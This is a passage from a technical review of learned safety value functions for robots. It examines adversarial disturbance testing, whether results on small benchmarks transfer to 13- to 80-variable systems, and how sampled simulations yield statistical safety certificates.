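Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac measured this error on a small race car, whose five state variables are its position along and across the road, speed, heading and steering angle. The car must avoid five obstacles and stay on the road while a bounded disturbance alters the rate of change of every variable. Five variables are few enough to solve the problem on a grid, and the solution gives both a reference value and a near-worst disturbance.

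Against the grid's disturbance, the learned controller failed from 10.4% of the states that the grid solution classifies as safe. The learned controller caused these failures, because the grid's controller stays safe from the same states. In 12% of the states where the grid's disturbance made the learned controller fail, the learned adversary did not. Anyone testing the controller against only the learned adversary would have counted those states as safe.

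The value network had a false-safe rate of 1.4% and wrongly rejected safe states at a rate of 20.4%, although Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac do not give the denominators. It was therefore mostly too cautious, despite the weak adversary. One possible reason is that the controller's weakness lowered the values more than the adversary's weakness raised them.

The disturbance computed on the grid is only approximately the worst case. The grid has about 91 million points, or roughly 39 per axis on average. If every axis has the same number of points, neighbouring points along the 20 m road are about half a metre apart, which is the length of the car. A more accurate solution might find disturbances that make the controller fail from more states.

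Training against even an imperfect adversary worked much better than training with random disturbances. Controllers trained with random disturbances, or with none, quickly became unsafe as the researchers raised the disturbance limit. The controller trained against the strongest adversary performed almost as well as the grid's controller.

### The attack-defence game

In their 2021 paper on reach-avoid learning, Hsu and colleagues tested a learned opponent without a grid solution. Two identical Dubins cars share a circular arena of radius 1. The attacker tries to reach a target of radius 0.5 at the centre without leaving the arena, and the defender tries to get within 0.25 of the attacker before it reaches the target. The attacker's moves are the control, and the defender's moves are the disturbance. One network learned the value of every combination of their moves, and both cars' strategies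 came from that network.

The researchers first simulated the two learned strategies against each other from 15⁶ states, about 11.4 million. They compared the outcomes with the network's predictions and found a false-success rate of 23.3% and a false-failure rate of 6.7%, where success means the attacker wins. They again don't specify the denominators for these rates.

These rates only measure how well the network predicts games between its own two players. To test the defender, Hsu and colleagues kept the learned attacker and replaced the defender's strategy with fixed sequences of moves. They divided 50 time steps into ten intervals and let the defender turn left, turn right or go straight throughout each interval, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. They tried every sequence from each start and kept the worst one for the attacker. If the attacker was still on its way to the target after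 the 50 steps, they ran a second round from there.

They applied this search to 500 starts from which the attacker had beaten the learned defender. In about 165 of them (33%), at least one sequence beat the attacker. If the same share holds elsewhere and the attacker wins 800 of 1,000 games against the learned defender, the search would fail to find a sequence that beats the attacker in only about 540 of those 800 games.

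The search can also miss sequences that would beat the attacker, because it makes the defender hold each move for five steps. The attacker escaped all 59,049 sequences, though only narrowly, from 1.2% of the starts where it had lost to the learned defender. The 33% is therefore a lower bound for the starts tested. If the defender could change its move at every step, a fixed sequence could do anything a reacting defender can, because the learned attacker always makes the same move in the same state. Covering all such sequences would take 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, simulations per start.

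Even when the search overturns an attacker's win, another attacker might still win from the same start. In one example, the learned defender chased the attacker directly and lost, while the search found a better sequence that blocked the way to the target. This sequence worked partly because the attacker played badly. The attacker could apparently still have reached the target first, but an odd turn by the defender had led to a combination of positions that was rare in training, where the network's values were inaccurate.

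### Results depend on the opponent

When exhaustive search is too expensive, researchers can play controllers against adversaries from other training runs. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *MAGICS*, did this with a pendulum that a controller must swing upright and keep there while an adversary pushes against it. They trained a controller and an adversary with each of three methods: their full method, a simplified version, and a baseline in which all networks learn at the same rate. The table shows how often each controller won:

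| Controller | Against the full method's adversary | Against the simplified version's adversary | Against the baseline's adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 66.5% | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Simplified version | 51.5% | 57.5% | 83.0% |
| Baseline | 61.3% | 60.3% | 80.3% |

The three controllers look about equally good against the baseline's adversary, with the simplified version slightly ahead, but the simplified version is clearly the worst against the full method's adversary. Testing with only the weakest adversary would have hidden this difference.

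There may also be no single strongest adversary. When Wang and colleagues repeated the pendulum experiment with another learning algorithm, each of the three controllers did worst against a different adversary. A more demanding test is to freeze a finished controller and train a new adversary against it alone, so that the controller doesn't change while the adversary learns.

Joint training is difficult because each network has to adapt to the other while both are changing. If the controller learns to resist pushes from the left, the adversary switches to the right, and the two can repeat this cycle without converging. Wang and colleagues prove that their method converges to an equilibrium if training starts close enough to one and the adversary learns sufficiently faster than the controller. At such an equilibrium, no small change to the adversary's weights makes it more harmful, but a completely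 different attack might do more harm, so a converged adversary may not be the worst case.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* also uses *ISAACS*-style training in its experiments. Its controllers had almost no safety violations over 1,500 runs with an adversarial disturbance in each of 11 simulated environments, mostly walking and running robots. The highest average cost was 0.03 per run, for a one-legged hopper, compared with 0.97 for one of the baselines. These results only cover the attacks the adversary found, and the runs do not measure how many successful attacks it missed.

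At each sampled state, Feng and colleagues' program tries each component of the disturbance at its upper and lower limits, checks which gives the lower learned value at the next step, and trains the adversary to imitate that choice. It trains the controller in the same way, but to imitate the choice that gives the higher value. This is more stable than training the two against each other, but where the learned value is wrong, the adversary may choose a harmless disturbance.

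They tested the result in a game with ten state variables, in which two pursuers try to catch a faster evader on a field with an obstacle in the middle. The pursuers are the controller and the evader is the disturbance. For comparison, they used a planner that samples many possible motions during the game. The table shows how often the pursuers caught the evader:

| Pursuers | Planner as evader | Learned evader |
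|---|---|---|
| Planner | 36% | 0% |
| Learned | 88% | 42% |

The same learned pursuers succeed in 88% of games against the planner's evader but 42% against a different one. The planner's evader tries to stay far away from the pursuers, which is evidently not the best way to escape them. These pursuers would catch the best possible evader in at most 42% of games from the same starts.

In a smaller game, a robot car has to avoid a person who moves at constant speed but can turn twice as fast as the car. This game has four state variables, so Feng and colleagues could also solve it with the grid solver OptimizedDP. They simulated 20,000 starts with each method and counted how often its value function disagreed with the outcome. The grid solution labelled 1,569 starts safe that ended in a collision, compared with 206 for the learned value function. It also predicted 10 collisions that did not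 happen, compared with 35 for the learned value function. Feng and colleagues attribute the grid solution's mistakes to numerical errors caused by the players' unequal abilities.

The learned value's lower count of 206 collisions from starts labelled safe is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it looks, because each controller faced its own method's adversary, and a weaker adversary would also cause fewer collisions. Running the learned controller against the grid solver's adversary, and the grid solver's controller against the learned adversary, would help show whether the lower count comes from a more accurate value or a weaker adversary.

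## Does accuracy on small problems carry over to large ones?

Some methods that do well on a small problem fail completely on a larger one. Researchers often trust a method's output for a robot with 13, 18 or 40 state variables because the method matches a grid solution on a problem with two to six. That match is good evidence that the training objective and the code are right, but the network for the larger robot is trained separately on different dynamics and has its own errors.

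### What a match can support

The same code runs for every robot, so a programming mistake, such as a wrong sign or a failure to cap the value at the current margin, would also show up on the braking car, where the true edge of the safe set is known. If the learned edge matches the true one, such mistakes are unlikely. A match also shows that this kind of network, trained this way, can find a correct value function, which the convergence theorems do not guarantee.

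The test on the car would miss other mistakes, such as a wrong unit in a drone's dynamics formula or margin, because the car uses neither. The fitting error also depends on the shape of the value function, the length of the horizon, the number of training states and the random starting weights, all of which change in the larger problem.

The best argument for trusting the larger network anyway is that the number of variables may matter less than it seems. Each new variable makes a grid a hundred times larger but adds only one input to a network. If the difficulty comes mainly from the shape of the value function, a method that is accurate on a small problem with a complicated value function should also be accurate on a large problem with a simple one.

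The 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues on DeepReach with MPC labels supports this. They measured success by the *verified volume*, the share of all states that a statistical test of simulated runs certifies as safe. For a 13-variable quadrotor, labels from 5,000 starting states gave a verified volume of 89.8%. For a race car with only seven variables, 150,000 starting states gave zero, and 300,000 gave about 76%. Feng and colleagues conclude that the data and computing time needed depend mainly on the problem's complexity.

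The same paper also contains a direct test of the inference. Feng and colleagues trained their method with and without the step that gradually extends the horizon backward in time:

| Verified volume | Vertical drone | Race car, 7 variables | Quadrotor, 13 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.62% | 76.08% | 93.69% |
| Without the gradual extension | 23.50% | 0% | 0% |

The drone's true safe set fills 26.22% of its state space, so both versions look good there. Testing the simpler version only on the drone would not have revealed that it fails on the other two. If complexity is what matters, small test problems are also poor guides because researchers tend to choose simple ones.

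### A 40-variable problem with a known answer

Measuring accuracy directly in many dimensions requires a large problem whose solution is known. Sharpless, Feng and colleagues (2024) constructed one, the *publisher-subscriber* system, in *Linear Supervision for Nonlinear, High-Dimensional Neural Control and Differential Games*. One variable (the publisher, x₀) influences all the others (the subscribers, x₁, x₂ and so on). Each subscriber has its own control and influences neither the publisher nor the other subscribers.

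Lee and colleagues use a version with 39 subscribers and no opponent:

ẋ₀ = −0.5 x₀

ẋᵢ = −x₀ − 0.5 xᵢ + 0.4 uᵢ − 20 x₀² xᵢ, with uᵢ between −0.5 and 0.5

All variables start between −1 and 1. The task is to bring x₀² plus the average of the xᵢ² below 0.25² at some moment within one second. There is nothing to avoid, so a positive value here means the system can reach the target.

Lee and colleagues compute the true value at any state in four steps:

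1. No control affects the publisher, so its whole future is known: x₀ shrinks by the factor e^(−0.5s) after s seconds.
2. Given the publisher's path, each subscriber follows a linear equation of its own. A formula gives the value it would have at time s without control, and the largest distance d(s) by which control can shift that value up or down.
3. The best control brings the subscriber to zero if it is within d(s) of zero, and d(s) closer to zero otherwise.
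4. The program combines the results for all subscribers at each possible arrival time and keeps the best time.

For example, suppose the publisher starts at 0 and every subscriber at 0.6. Without control, the subscribers would shrink to 0.364 after one second. Control can lower this by another 0.157, to 0.207, which is inside the target. If they start at 0.7, they reach only 0.267 and miss the target. The calculation is the same for 39 subscribers or 79, because each extra subscriber only adds another copy of the same formula.

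Sharpless and colleagues had a system of 50 variables with an opponent, so they used a different reference. They split the system into 49 two-variable games, solved each by dynamic programming, and added up the values. They state that the sum equals the value of the full game. However, each small game's value is taken at the best moment for that game, while the full system has to be in the target at a single moment. The sum is exact if those best moments coincide, as they do when all subscribers start at the same value. Otherwise, it can make the target look easier to reach than it is. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem because they choose the time last.

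### What the missing connections leave out

The known answer depends on the subscribers having separate controls, but on most robots one control serves several purposes. For example, a quadrotor tilts to move sideways, which reduces the thrust holding it up.

*Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations*, by He, Mariappan and colleagues, studies the errors that arise when a system is split into smaller problems even though its parts share controls. Its simplest example is a point moving in a plane with a limit on its total speed. Suppose the limit is 1 m/s and the point is 3 m away from a square target both horizontally and vertically. If the task is split into two one-dimensional problems, it seems to take 3 seconds, because each problem assumes the full speed for its own direction. The straight line to the corner of the square is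 4.24 m long, so the point needs 4.24 seconds. The paper calls the states where the combined value is wrong *leaking corners*. They occur when a robot must satisfy several target conditions at once, or avoid several failure sets, with controls that the parts share.

The feature that provides a reference in 40 dimensions also makes the benchmark unlike a robot, because it removes any trade-off between subscribers. The subscribers are also interchangeable, the target is a single smooth region, and every variable drifts towards it or can be pushed there. Accuracy on this system shows that a network can handle 40 inputs, but it is little evidence that the network can handle trade-offs between controls or sharp-edged obstacles.

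Sharpless and colleagues found that the more accurate of two training methods on a benchmark did worse on a quadrotor. Both methods use solutions of a simplified linear system as extra training labels. One phases the labels out during training. The other adds a variable that blends the linear system into the real one, and uses the labels only at the linear end. On the 50-variable benchmark, blending cut the mean squared error about 24-fold compared with training on the equation alone, while phasing out cut it 3.5-fold. On the 10-variable quadrotor, phasing out gave a verified volume of 94.89%, and blending gave 88.92%.

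### Results in 40 and 80 dimensions

Lee and colleagues compared the same four methods on this system as on the vertical drone. The task is to reach a target, so the dangerous errors are false successes.

| Method | IoU (judged by rollouts) | False successes, of predicted successes (judged by rollouts) | Distance between edges (judged by the reference) | Slices with the wrong number of curves (judged by the reference) |
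|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DeepReach | 0.927 | 6.60% | 0.566 | 58% |
| DeepReach with MPC labels | 0.983 | 0.25% | 0.424 | 72% |
| Steer2Reach | 0.968 | 2.53% | 0.553 | 62% |
| Contract2Reach | 0.963 | 3.04% | 0.350 | 27% |

The two checks ranked the methods in the same order on the drone, but they disagree here. DeepReach with MPC labels has the best overlap and by far the fewest false successes, but its edge has the wrong number of curves on 72% of the slices, and it has no edge on 9%. Contract2Reach, which was the best method on the drone by every measure, is third in overlap here and has twelve times as many false successes as DeepReach with MPC labels, but its edges are the most accurate.

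In 2026, Feng and colleagues tested their gradient-free method on the same kind of system with 40 and 80 variables. They compared the predictions directly with the known solution, so the controllers played no part in the error rates:

| Method | False successes, of truly unreachable states (40 / 80 variables) | False failures, of truly reachable states (40 / 80 variables) | Mean squared error (40 / 80 variables) |
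|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach with MPC labels | 2.6% / 2.1% | 0.001% / 0% | 0.007 / 0.026 |
| ISAACS | 23.3% / 25.6% | 76.2% / 78.7% | 1.717 / 5.886 |
| Feng and colleagues | 2.3% / 2.1% | 0.03% / 0.005% | 0.006 / 0.023 |

Doubling the number of variables did not visibly reduce the accuracy of DeepReach or the new method. Their squared error roughly quadrupled, but only because the margin is a sum over the subscribers, and that sum doubled in scale. This is the best evidence so far that more variables alone need not ruin accuracy.

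With 40 variables, ISAACS, the reinforcement-learning baseline, barely distinguished reachable states from unreachable ones. It predicted success for 23.8% of the reachable states and 23.3% of the unreachable ones. Yet on the five-variable race car in the previous section, where a grid solution was available, its false-safe rate was only 1.4%. The tests also differed in ways other than size, since the race car had an adversarial disturbance and a different group ran the 40-variable test. Still, the five-variable result would have been a very poor guide to the 40-variable one.

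### Where uniform samples fall

These studies measure overlap and error rates on states drawn uniformly from a box that spans each variable's range. When the state has many dimensions, these samples are very different from the states a person would pick by hand.

Take a cube and mark off the outer 5% at each end of every axis. The part left in the middle has sides 90% as long, so with n axes it holds 0.9ⁿ of the volume. The rest lies in the outer layer:

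| Axes | Share of the volume in the outer layer |
|---|---|
| 3 | 27% |
| 13 | 75% |
| 40 | 98.5% |
| 80 | 99.98% |

In 40 dimensions, almost every uniform sample has at least one variable close to its limit, but a robot in normal operation is rarely in such a state. The 13-variable quadrotor has six speeds, three for movement and three for rotation, each ranging from −5 to 5. In slow, steady flight all six are between −1 and 1, which is true of only about 64 in a million uniform samples. If a network wrongly labeled all 64 as safe, its false-safe rate would rise by less than 0.01 percentage points.

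In the 40-variable benchmark, uniform samples differ mainly in the publisher's value, x₀. Each of the 39 subscribers can be anywhere between −1 and 1, but the average of their squares is about 0.33, give or take 0.05, in each sample. According to Lee and colleagues' formula, the system can reach the target from nearly all uniform samples with |x₀| below 0.4 and from almost none with |x₀| above 0.4.

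A rule that uses only the publisher, not the other 39 variables, would therefore have an overlap of about 0.98 under the best control, with one or two false successes per hundred predicted successes. That is as good as the best network in the first table, so an overlap of 0.983 is weak evidence that a network has learned how the subscribers affect the value.

Each slice tests this by varying the publisher and a few subscribers together while holding the rest at a fixed number. On one slice, with 36 subscribers fixed at +1, DeepReach with MPC labels found no edge at two of the five learning rates. The chance that a uniform sample has those 36 subscribers all above 0.9 is about 1 in 10⁴⁷, so random sampling would in practice never reveal the error. The error matters only if the system reaches states like these, which an artificial benchmark cannot show.

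Sampling affects training as well. Feng and colleagues sample the entire state space, which they list as a limitation because it scales poorly. Lee and colleagues concentrate on the edge. In most time slices, 42% of their starting states lie on the predicted edge, 28% come from earlier simulated runs, and 30% are sampled uniformly. They find the edge by searching between states where the network's value has opposite signs. This helps refine an edge that the network already has, but if the network has missed a thin strip, there may be no sign change to find. Contract2Reach's errors in 40 dimensions are indeed concentrated on slices with narrow strips.

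### Settings that worked on the small problem

A network's accuracy also depends on training settings such as the learning rate, and settings tuned on a small problem may not suit a large one. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, DeepReach with MPC labels improved steadily on the vertical drone as the learning rate increased. On the 40-variable system, its edges changed irregularly with the learning rate, and a small change could turn a good edge into a bad one.

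| Method | IoU on the drone | IoU on the quadrotor | IoU on the 40-variable system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DeepReach | 0.149 ± 0.023 | 0.916 ± 0.010 | 0.523 ± 0.479 |
| DeepReach with MPC labels | 0.965 ± 0.015 | 0.998 ± 0.001 | 0.980 ± 0.004 |
| Steer2Reach | 0.945 ± 0.009 | 0.941 ± 0.010 | 0.944 ± 0.027 |
| Contract2Reach | 0.995 ± 0.001 | 0.995 ± 0.001 | 0.922 ± 0.031 |

The numbers are means and standard deviations over the learning rates, with overlap judged by rollouts. For the original DeepReach, the spread in the last column is so wide that at least one learning rate must have given an overlap close to zero, although the best gave 0.927. Contract2Reach's results hardly varied with the learning rate for the drone, but their spread was about thirty times larger for the 40-variable system.

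Choosing the run with the best overlap does not ensure the right number of curves. For DeepReach with MPC labels, that run had the wrong number on 72% of the slices, compared with an average of 52% over all learning rates.

Runs can agree with each other and still be inaccurate. On one 40-variable slice, the true edge consists of four curves, and DeepReach with MPC labels found the same two of them at every learning rate. Without the reference, someone might have trusted the five runs because they agreed. The quadrotor has no reference, so Lee and colleagues could show only that the edges from different learning rates nearly coincide.

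### Two quadrotors with 13 variables

DeepReach with MPC labels did very well on one 13-variable quadrotor problem and failed on another. In the first, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2025, the drone must avoid a vertical post. Lee and colleagues reused this problem and, using rollouts as the reference, measured an overlap of 0.998 and found that 0.14% of the starts predicted safe were unsafe. On the second, the gate problem from the 2026 paper, the verified volume was zero, even though the test allowed a failure rate of 1%, ten times as high as in the 2025 paper.

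| | Post | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | infinitely tall cylinder, radius 0.5 m | infinite wall with an opening 1 m wide and 1 m high |
| Limits on speed and rotation | none in the failure set | forward speed 0.5 to 4.5 m/s, sideways and vertical speed up to 2 m/s, rotation up to 4.5 rad/s |
| Thrust | −20 to 20 N | 0 to 19.6 N |
| Verified volume, DeepReach with MPC labels | 93.69% | 0% |
| Verified volume, best method tested | 93.69% | 3.65% |

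The post problem is easier than it looks because its 13 variables reduce to nine quantities that matter, though that is still too many for a grid. The post is infinitely tall, so the drone's height and vertical speed don't affect whether it hits the post, and falling is never a failure. Four of the variables describe the drone's orientation, which has only three degrees of freedom. Rotating the whole scene around the post also changes nothing, which removes one more quantity.

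Most states in the post problem are also safe. The failure set fills 3.09% of the state space, and Feng and colleagues certified 93.69% as safe. So in at most about 3% of states, the drone is clear of the post but can no longer avoid it. A function that returned the current margin, as if the drone could stop instantly, would be wrong only in those states. With a controller as good as Feng and colleagues', its overlap would be about 0.97. If Lee and colleagues sampled the same region, the original DeepReach (0.929) and Steer2Reach (0.950) had lower overlap than this function, which ignores the drone's future motion.

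The original DeepReach has an overlap of 0.186 on the simple drone and 0.929 on the quadrotor, which has more dimensions. Feng and colleagues found its value function far too optimistic on both. The overlap is higher on the quadrotor because well over 90% of its states are safe, compared with only about a quarter of the drone's, so calling too many states safe lowers the overlap much less. An overlap is therefore hard to interpret without the score that a trivial guess would get on the same problem.

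In the gate problem, by contrast, failure is unavoidable from most random starts, and the safe set is a small region with sharp edges where the gate and the speed limits meet. Feng and colleagues attribute DeepReach's failure to the sine functions in its network, which produced ripples in the value near the gate. This is plausible because the new method uses ReLU units and recovered a safe set. But the new method also trains the controller and divides up the horizon differently, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Poor tuning is less likely here than for most failed baselines, because two of the researchers who developed DeepReach with MPC labels also worked on the gate study.

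A small test would be more informative about the gate problem if it kept the features that make the gate difficult. A drone that moves only in a vertical plane has six variables: two for position, two for velocity, and one each for tilt and rotation rate. A coarse grid can just barely handle six variables, and the problem would still include gravity, the speed limits and the upper and lower edges of the opening. The full drone can also fly in this plane, so any state that is safe for the planar drone is safe for the full one. If the grid found a state safe and the 13-variable network labelled it unsafe, the network would be wrong, unless the disagreement came from the grid's numerical error.

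## When does a sample of simulations become a guarantee?

If 2,292 simulated runs from random starts in a predicted safe set all succeed, then at most 1% of that set fails under the same controller, unless the sample was a one-in-ten-billion fluke. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) uses calculations of this kind to certify learned value functions. The calculation needs no reference solution, and the number of runs does not depend on the number of state variables. But the guarantee holds only for starts drawn from the same distribution as the sample, and the states a robot reaches in operation rarely follow that distribution.

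### How many runs are enough

Let S be a set of starting states, such as all states with Vθ(x) > δ for some level δ. Draw N states from S at random and independently, and run the controller from each. If a share p of S fails, one draw misses the failing states with probability 1 − p, and all N draws miss them with probability (1 − p)^N. If p is larger than ε, this probability is below (1 − ε)^N. So if N is large enough that

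(1 − ε)^N ≤ β

and no run fails, one can conclude that at most a share ε of S fails. The chance that a worse set passes the test is at most β. Solving for N gives N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε). With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰ this is 2,291.05, hence 2,292 runs.

Extra confidence requires relatively few additional runs. Lowering β from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹⁶ raises the number of runs from 2,292 to 3,666, whereas lowering ε from 1% to 0.1% instead raises it to 23,015. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) gives a minimum of 59 samples for ε = β = 0.05, which agrees with the formula.

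A state "fails" if its rollout enters the failure set. Without disturbances, every truly unsafe state in S fails, so the bound covers those states too.

### Trimming the set until nothing fails

Usually some runs do fail. The method in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, which Lin and Bansal published in 2022, then shrinks the set and tries again:

1. Draw N states from the current set, which at first is the whole state space.
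2. Run the learned controller from each state.
3. If any run fails, set δ to the highest learned value among the failed starts, keep only the states with Vθ above δ, and return to step 1.
4. If no run fails, stop and certify the current set.

The loop typically ended after three or four rounds. A bad set could pass by luck in any round, so the chance of a wrong certificate over M rounds is at most Mβ. The increase from β to Mβ hardly matters at β = 10⁻¹⁶, the value Lin and Bansal used.

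They set ε = 0.001 and drew 75,683 states per round. This comes from a simplified formula, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1), which asks for about twice as many runs as necessary. The exact condition requires 36,823. They then tested the certified sets on a million fresh samples:

| System | State variables | Reduction of the learned safe set | Failures in a million fresh runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car avoiding a circle | 3 | 0% | 32 |
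| Three Dubins cars avoiding each other | 9 | 26% | 5 |
| Rocket that has to reach a landing zone | 6 | not reported | 5 |

The certificate would have allowed 1,000 failures per million. The true number is normally much lower, because a set with no failures in 75,683 runs typically has a failure rate of around one in 75,683, or 13 per million.

For the single car, δ was −0.0016. The network was slightly too conservative, so the method could add to the safe set some states that the network had labelled unsafe.

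Lin and Bansal also stopped training a single-car network after 8,000 steps instead of 100,000, to see what the method would do with a poor value function. The method raised δ to 0.37, which was more than the obstacle's radius of 0.25. The recovered set was safe, with 3 failures in a million runs. But the network's errors were concentrated at one heading, and the higher threshold removed safe states at all headings. Lin and Bansal then trained another network to predict where the errors were, sorted the states into ten groups and chose a separate δ for each, which increased the certified volume by 35%.

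### Allowing some failures

A single bad state can make the iterative method discard most of the safe set. Suppose the value function of the braking car is correct, but a glitch in the controller makes the car crash from one sampled state, 40 m from the wall at 10 m/s. The value there is +30, so the method discards every state with a value of 30 or less, which is 63% of the safe set for positions up to 60 m and speeds up to 20 m/s. Running more simulations makes the problem worse, because a larger sample is more likely to contain such a state.

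Lin and Bansal therefore moved to a bound that tolerates failures. If k of the N runs fail, then with confidence 1 − β the failing share is at most ε, where ε satisfies

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer when the true share of failures is ε. With k = 0 it reduces to (1 − ε)^N. Certifying 1% at β = 10⁻¹⁰ takes 2,621 runs if one fails and about 4,640 if ten fail. In the example with the glitch, one failure in 75,683 runs raises ε from 0.049% to 0.054% at β = 10⁻¹⁶, and the whole safe set is kept.

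The bound also allows for the chance that a sample's failure rate is low by luck. In the two-by-two table used earlier, 30 of 3,000 predicted-safe starts failed, which is 1%. At β = 10⁻¹⁰, we can certify only that at most 2.7% of the predicted safe set fails.

The researchers applied this to the three cars with N = 3,684,118, the exact number of runs that certifies 99.999% safety at β = 10⁻¹⁶ if none fails. The largest set without failures filled 56% of the state space. By accepting 99.974% safety instead, they could certify 81%. They also report a sample of this size with 731 failures, an observed rate of 0.020%. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.021% with 90% confidence and about 0.027% at β = 10⁻¹⁶, so with millions of runs, requiring much higher confidence raises the bound only slightly.

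The formula assumes that the set does not depend on the sample. If someone tries 100 levels of δ on the same runs and keeps the best, the risk of being misled can be as high as 100β, because each level adds a risk of up to β. That is still negligible at β = 10⁻¹⁶, but not at larger values. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses this method as a baseline with β = 0.1, tries 80 combinations of level and sample size, and in one variant keeps the combination with the smallest ε. Eighty risks of 10% add up to more than 100%, so this bound gives no guarantee for the chosen combination, and the 0.3% listed for it in the paper's two-variable tests is probably too optimistic.

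### The same bound from conformal prediction

Lin and Bansal also derive the bound from *split conformal prediction*, a popular way of putting error bars on machine-learning models. The method ranks the N rollouts by J, worst first. A new start from the same distribution is equally likely to land in any of the N + 1 positions in this order, and it can fail only if it lands in the first k + 1. Its chance of failing is therefore at most (k + 1)/(N + 1).

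For 2,292 runs without a failure, this gives 0.04%, which looks much better than 1%. The difference is that 0.04% is an average over all the samples one might have drawn, some of them misleading, whereas the 1% holds for all but one sample in ten billion. Lin and Bansal connect the two by describing the safe share of S with a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. Its mean is (N − k)/(N + 1), and cutting off the lowest β of its probability gives the binomial inequality again. They prove that split conformal prediction reduces to the sampling method in general, so a "conformal" certificate for a safe set promises no more and no less than a "scenario" one. (Strictly, the ranking argument requires one to fix k before the simulations. The binomial bound holds for whatever k they produce.)

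Conformal prediction can also bound the size of the error instead of counting failures. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) uses it to bound the gap between the learned value and the safety that the learned policy achieves. Such a bound can serve as a buffer when approving states, but its percentage refers to all starts, including those that aren't approved. Suppose the learned value is at most 0.4 m too high for 99% of starts, and only states with Vθ above 0.4 m are approved. If only 5% of starts pass this threshold and the remaining 1% with larger errors are all among them, a fifth of the approved starts could fail. Sampling from the approved set itself, as Lin and Bansal do, avoids this problem.

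### When no level is good enough

Changing δ helps only if the learned function ranks states in roughly the right order. When Lin and Bansal gave the rocket two no-go zones next to the landing zone, the ranking was so poor that no level of the learned function could be certified at 99.99%, although the controller landed safely from many states.

Their remedy is to retrain the network on the rollout values J of its own controller. Errors on the cautious side get a weight of only 0.001, so that training concentrates on removing false-safe states. They then certify the retrained function in the same way:

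| System | State variables | Certified share of the state space | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Dubins cars | 9 | 78.2% | 80% |
| Rocket | 6 | 33.4% | 36.6% |
| Rocket with no-go zones | 6 | 0% | 19% |

All figures are for ε = 10⁻⁴ and β = 10⁻¹⁶. For the rocket without no-go zones, most of the gain came from states whose trajectories leave the region used in training. The values at those states were wrong, but the controller still worked.

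Deglurkar and colleagues drop the levels. They fit a flexible statistical model that starts from the learned value function, and they choose each new simulation near the current edge of the set, where mistakes are most likely. These samples are not independent, so the formulas above do not apply, and the researchers derive a different bound that depends on how many points the procedure selects. They tested the method on a race between two drones with 12 state variables, but varied only two to four of them at a time. The method needed fewer simulations than almost all the baselines and balanced the two kinds of error better, especially on a slice that the original training had rarely covered. Its bound on the error was about 2% with two variables and 1.2% with four. The lower figure isn't an improvement, because the researchers had also relaxed one of the confidence levels from 95% to 85%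 and averaged only over the runs that finished within 70 iterations.

### Verified volume

This certificate is the statistical test behind the *verified volume* from the previous section, the share of the state space that one can certify at a fixed ε and β by choosing the best level δ. Some papers call this share the recovered volume. Feng and colleagues (2026) use ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, and argue that error rates do not allow a fair comparison of safety certificates.

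False-positive rates were misleading in the narrow-passage test, at 0% for a network that approved nothing and 100% for one whose controller almost always succeeded. The verified volume corrects this. It is 0% for the first network and the entire test region for the second, because 286 failures in 100,000 runs certify a failure rate of at most 0.41%.

A more basic reason to prefer this score is that it compares every method against the same quantity, whereas rollout-based error rates and overlaps measure each method against its own controller. If the verified volume is 80% at ε = 1% and there is no disturbance, then at least 79.2% of the state space is truly safe. The truly safe fraction is the same for every method, so the method with the highest lower bound has come closest to it. To score well, a method needs both a controller that keeps the robot safe and a value function that identifies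 the states from which it does.

*Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026), which introduced Steer2Reach, reports scores for the uncorrected networks instead, as a more direct comparison. This has some merit, because choosing δ hides certain errors. For the braking car, V* + 3 gets the same verified volume as V*, since δ = 3 corrects it perfectly, but anyone who uses the raw network with a threshold of zero will crash. A paper can easily report both the uncorrected scores, which measure the network as trained, and the verified volume, which measures what can be salvaged by correcting it.

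### What the percentage refers to

A 99% certificate means that at least 99% of the starts in S, weighted as in the sample, survive under this controller, in this simulator, for this length of time and with the disturbances the simulator produced. Changing any of these requires new runs. Lin and Bansal include no disturbances in their case studies and leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

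The certificate also doesn't mean that each state is 99% safe, because in a simulator without randomness, every run from a given state has the same outcome. If a robot starts 30% of its runs in the failing 1% of the set, it fails 30% of the time, and the certificate is still correct. A delivery robot that starts every trip at a charging station in that 1% fails on every trip.

If the robot's actual starts are distributed differently from the sample, but are nowhere more than c times as concentrated, the failure rate is at most cε. With many state variables, c is usually very large. In the quadrotor example from the previous section, slow and steady flight makes up 64 in a million uniform samples. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1% within that region from uniform samples, ε would have to be 6.4 × 10⁻⁷, which takes about 36 million runs at β = 10⁻¹⁰. Sampling directly from the slow-flight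 region gives the same guarantee with 2,292 runs.

A safety filter causes a less obvious shift, because it takes over only at the threshold and so nearly all takeovers happen at the edge of the certified set. Suppose the braking car's learned value is 30 cm too high everywhere. Only 0.6% of the predicted-safe states with positions up to 60 m and speeds up to 20 m/s are then false-safe, and 100,000 runs with full braking as the controller would certify the entire set at ε = 1%. But the filter always brakes 30 cm too late, so a car that drives at the wall hits it every time, at 1.7 m/s.

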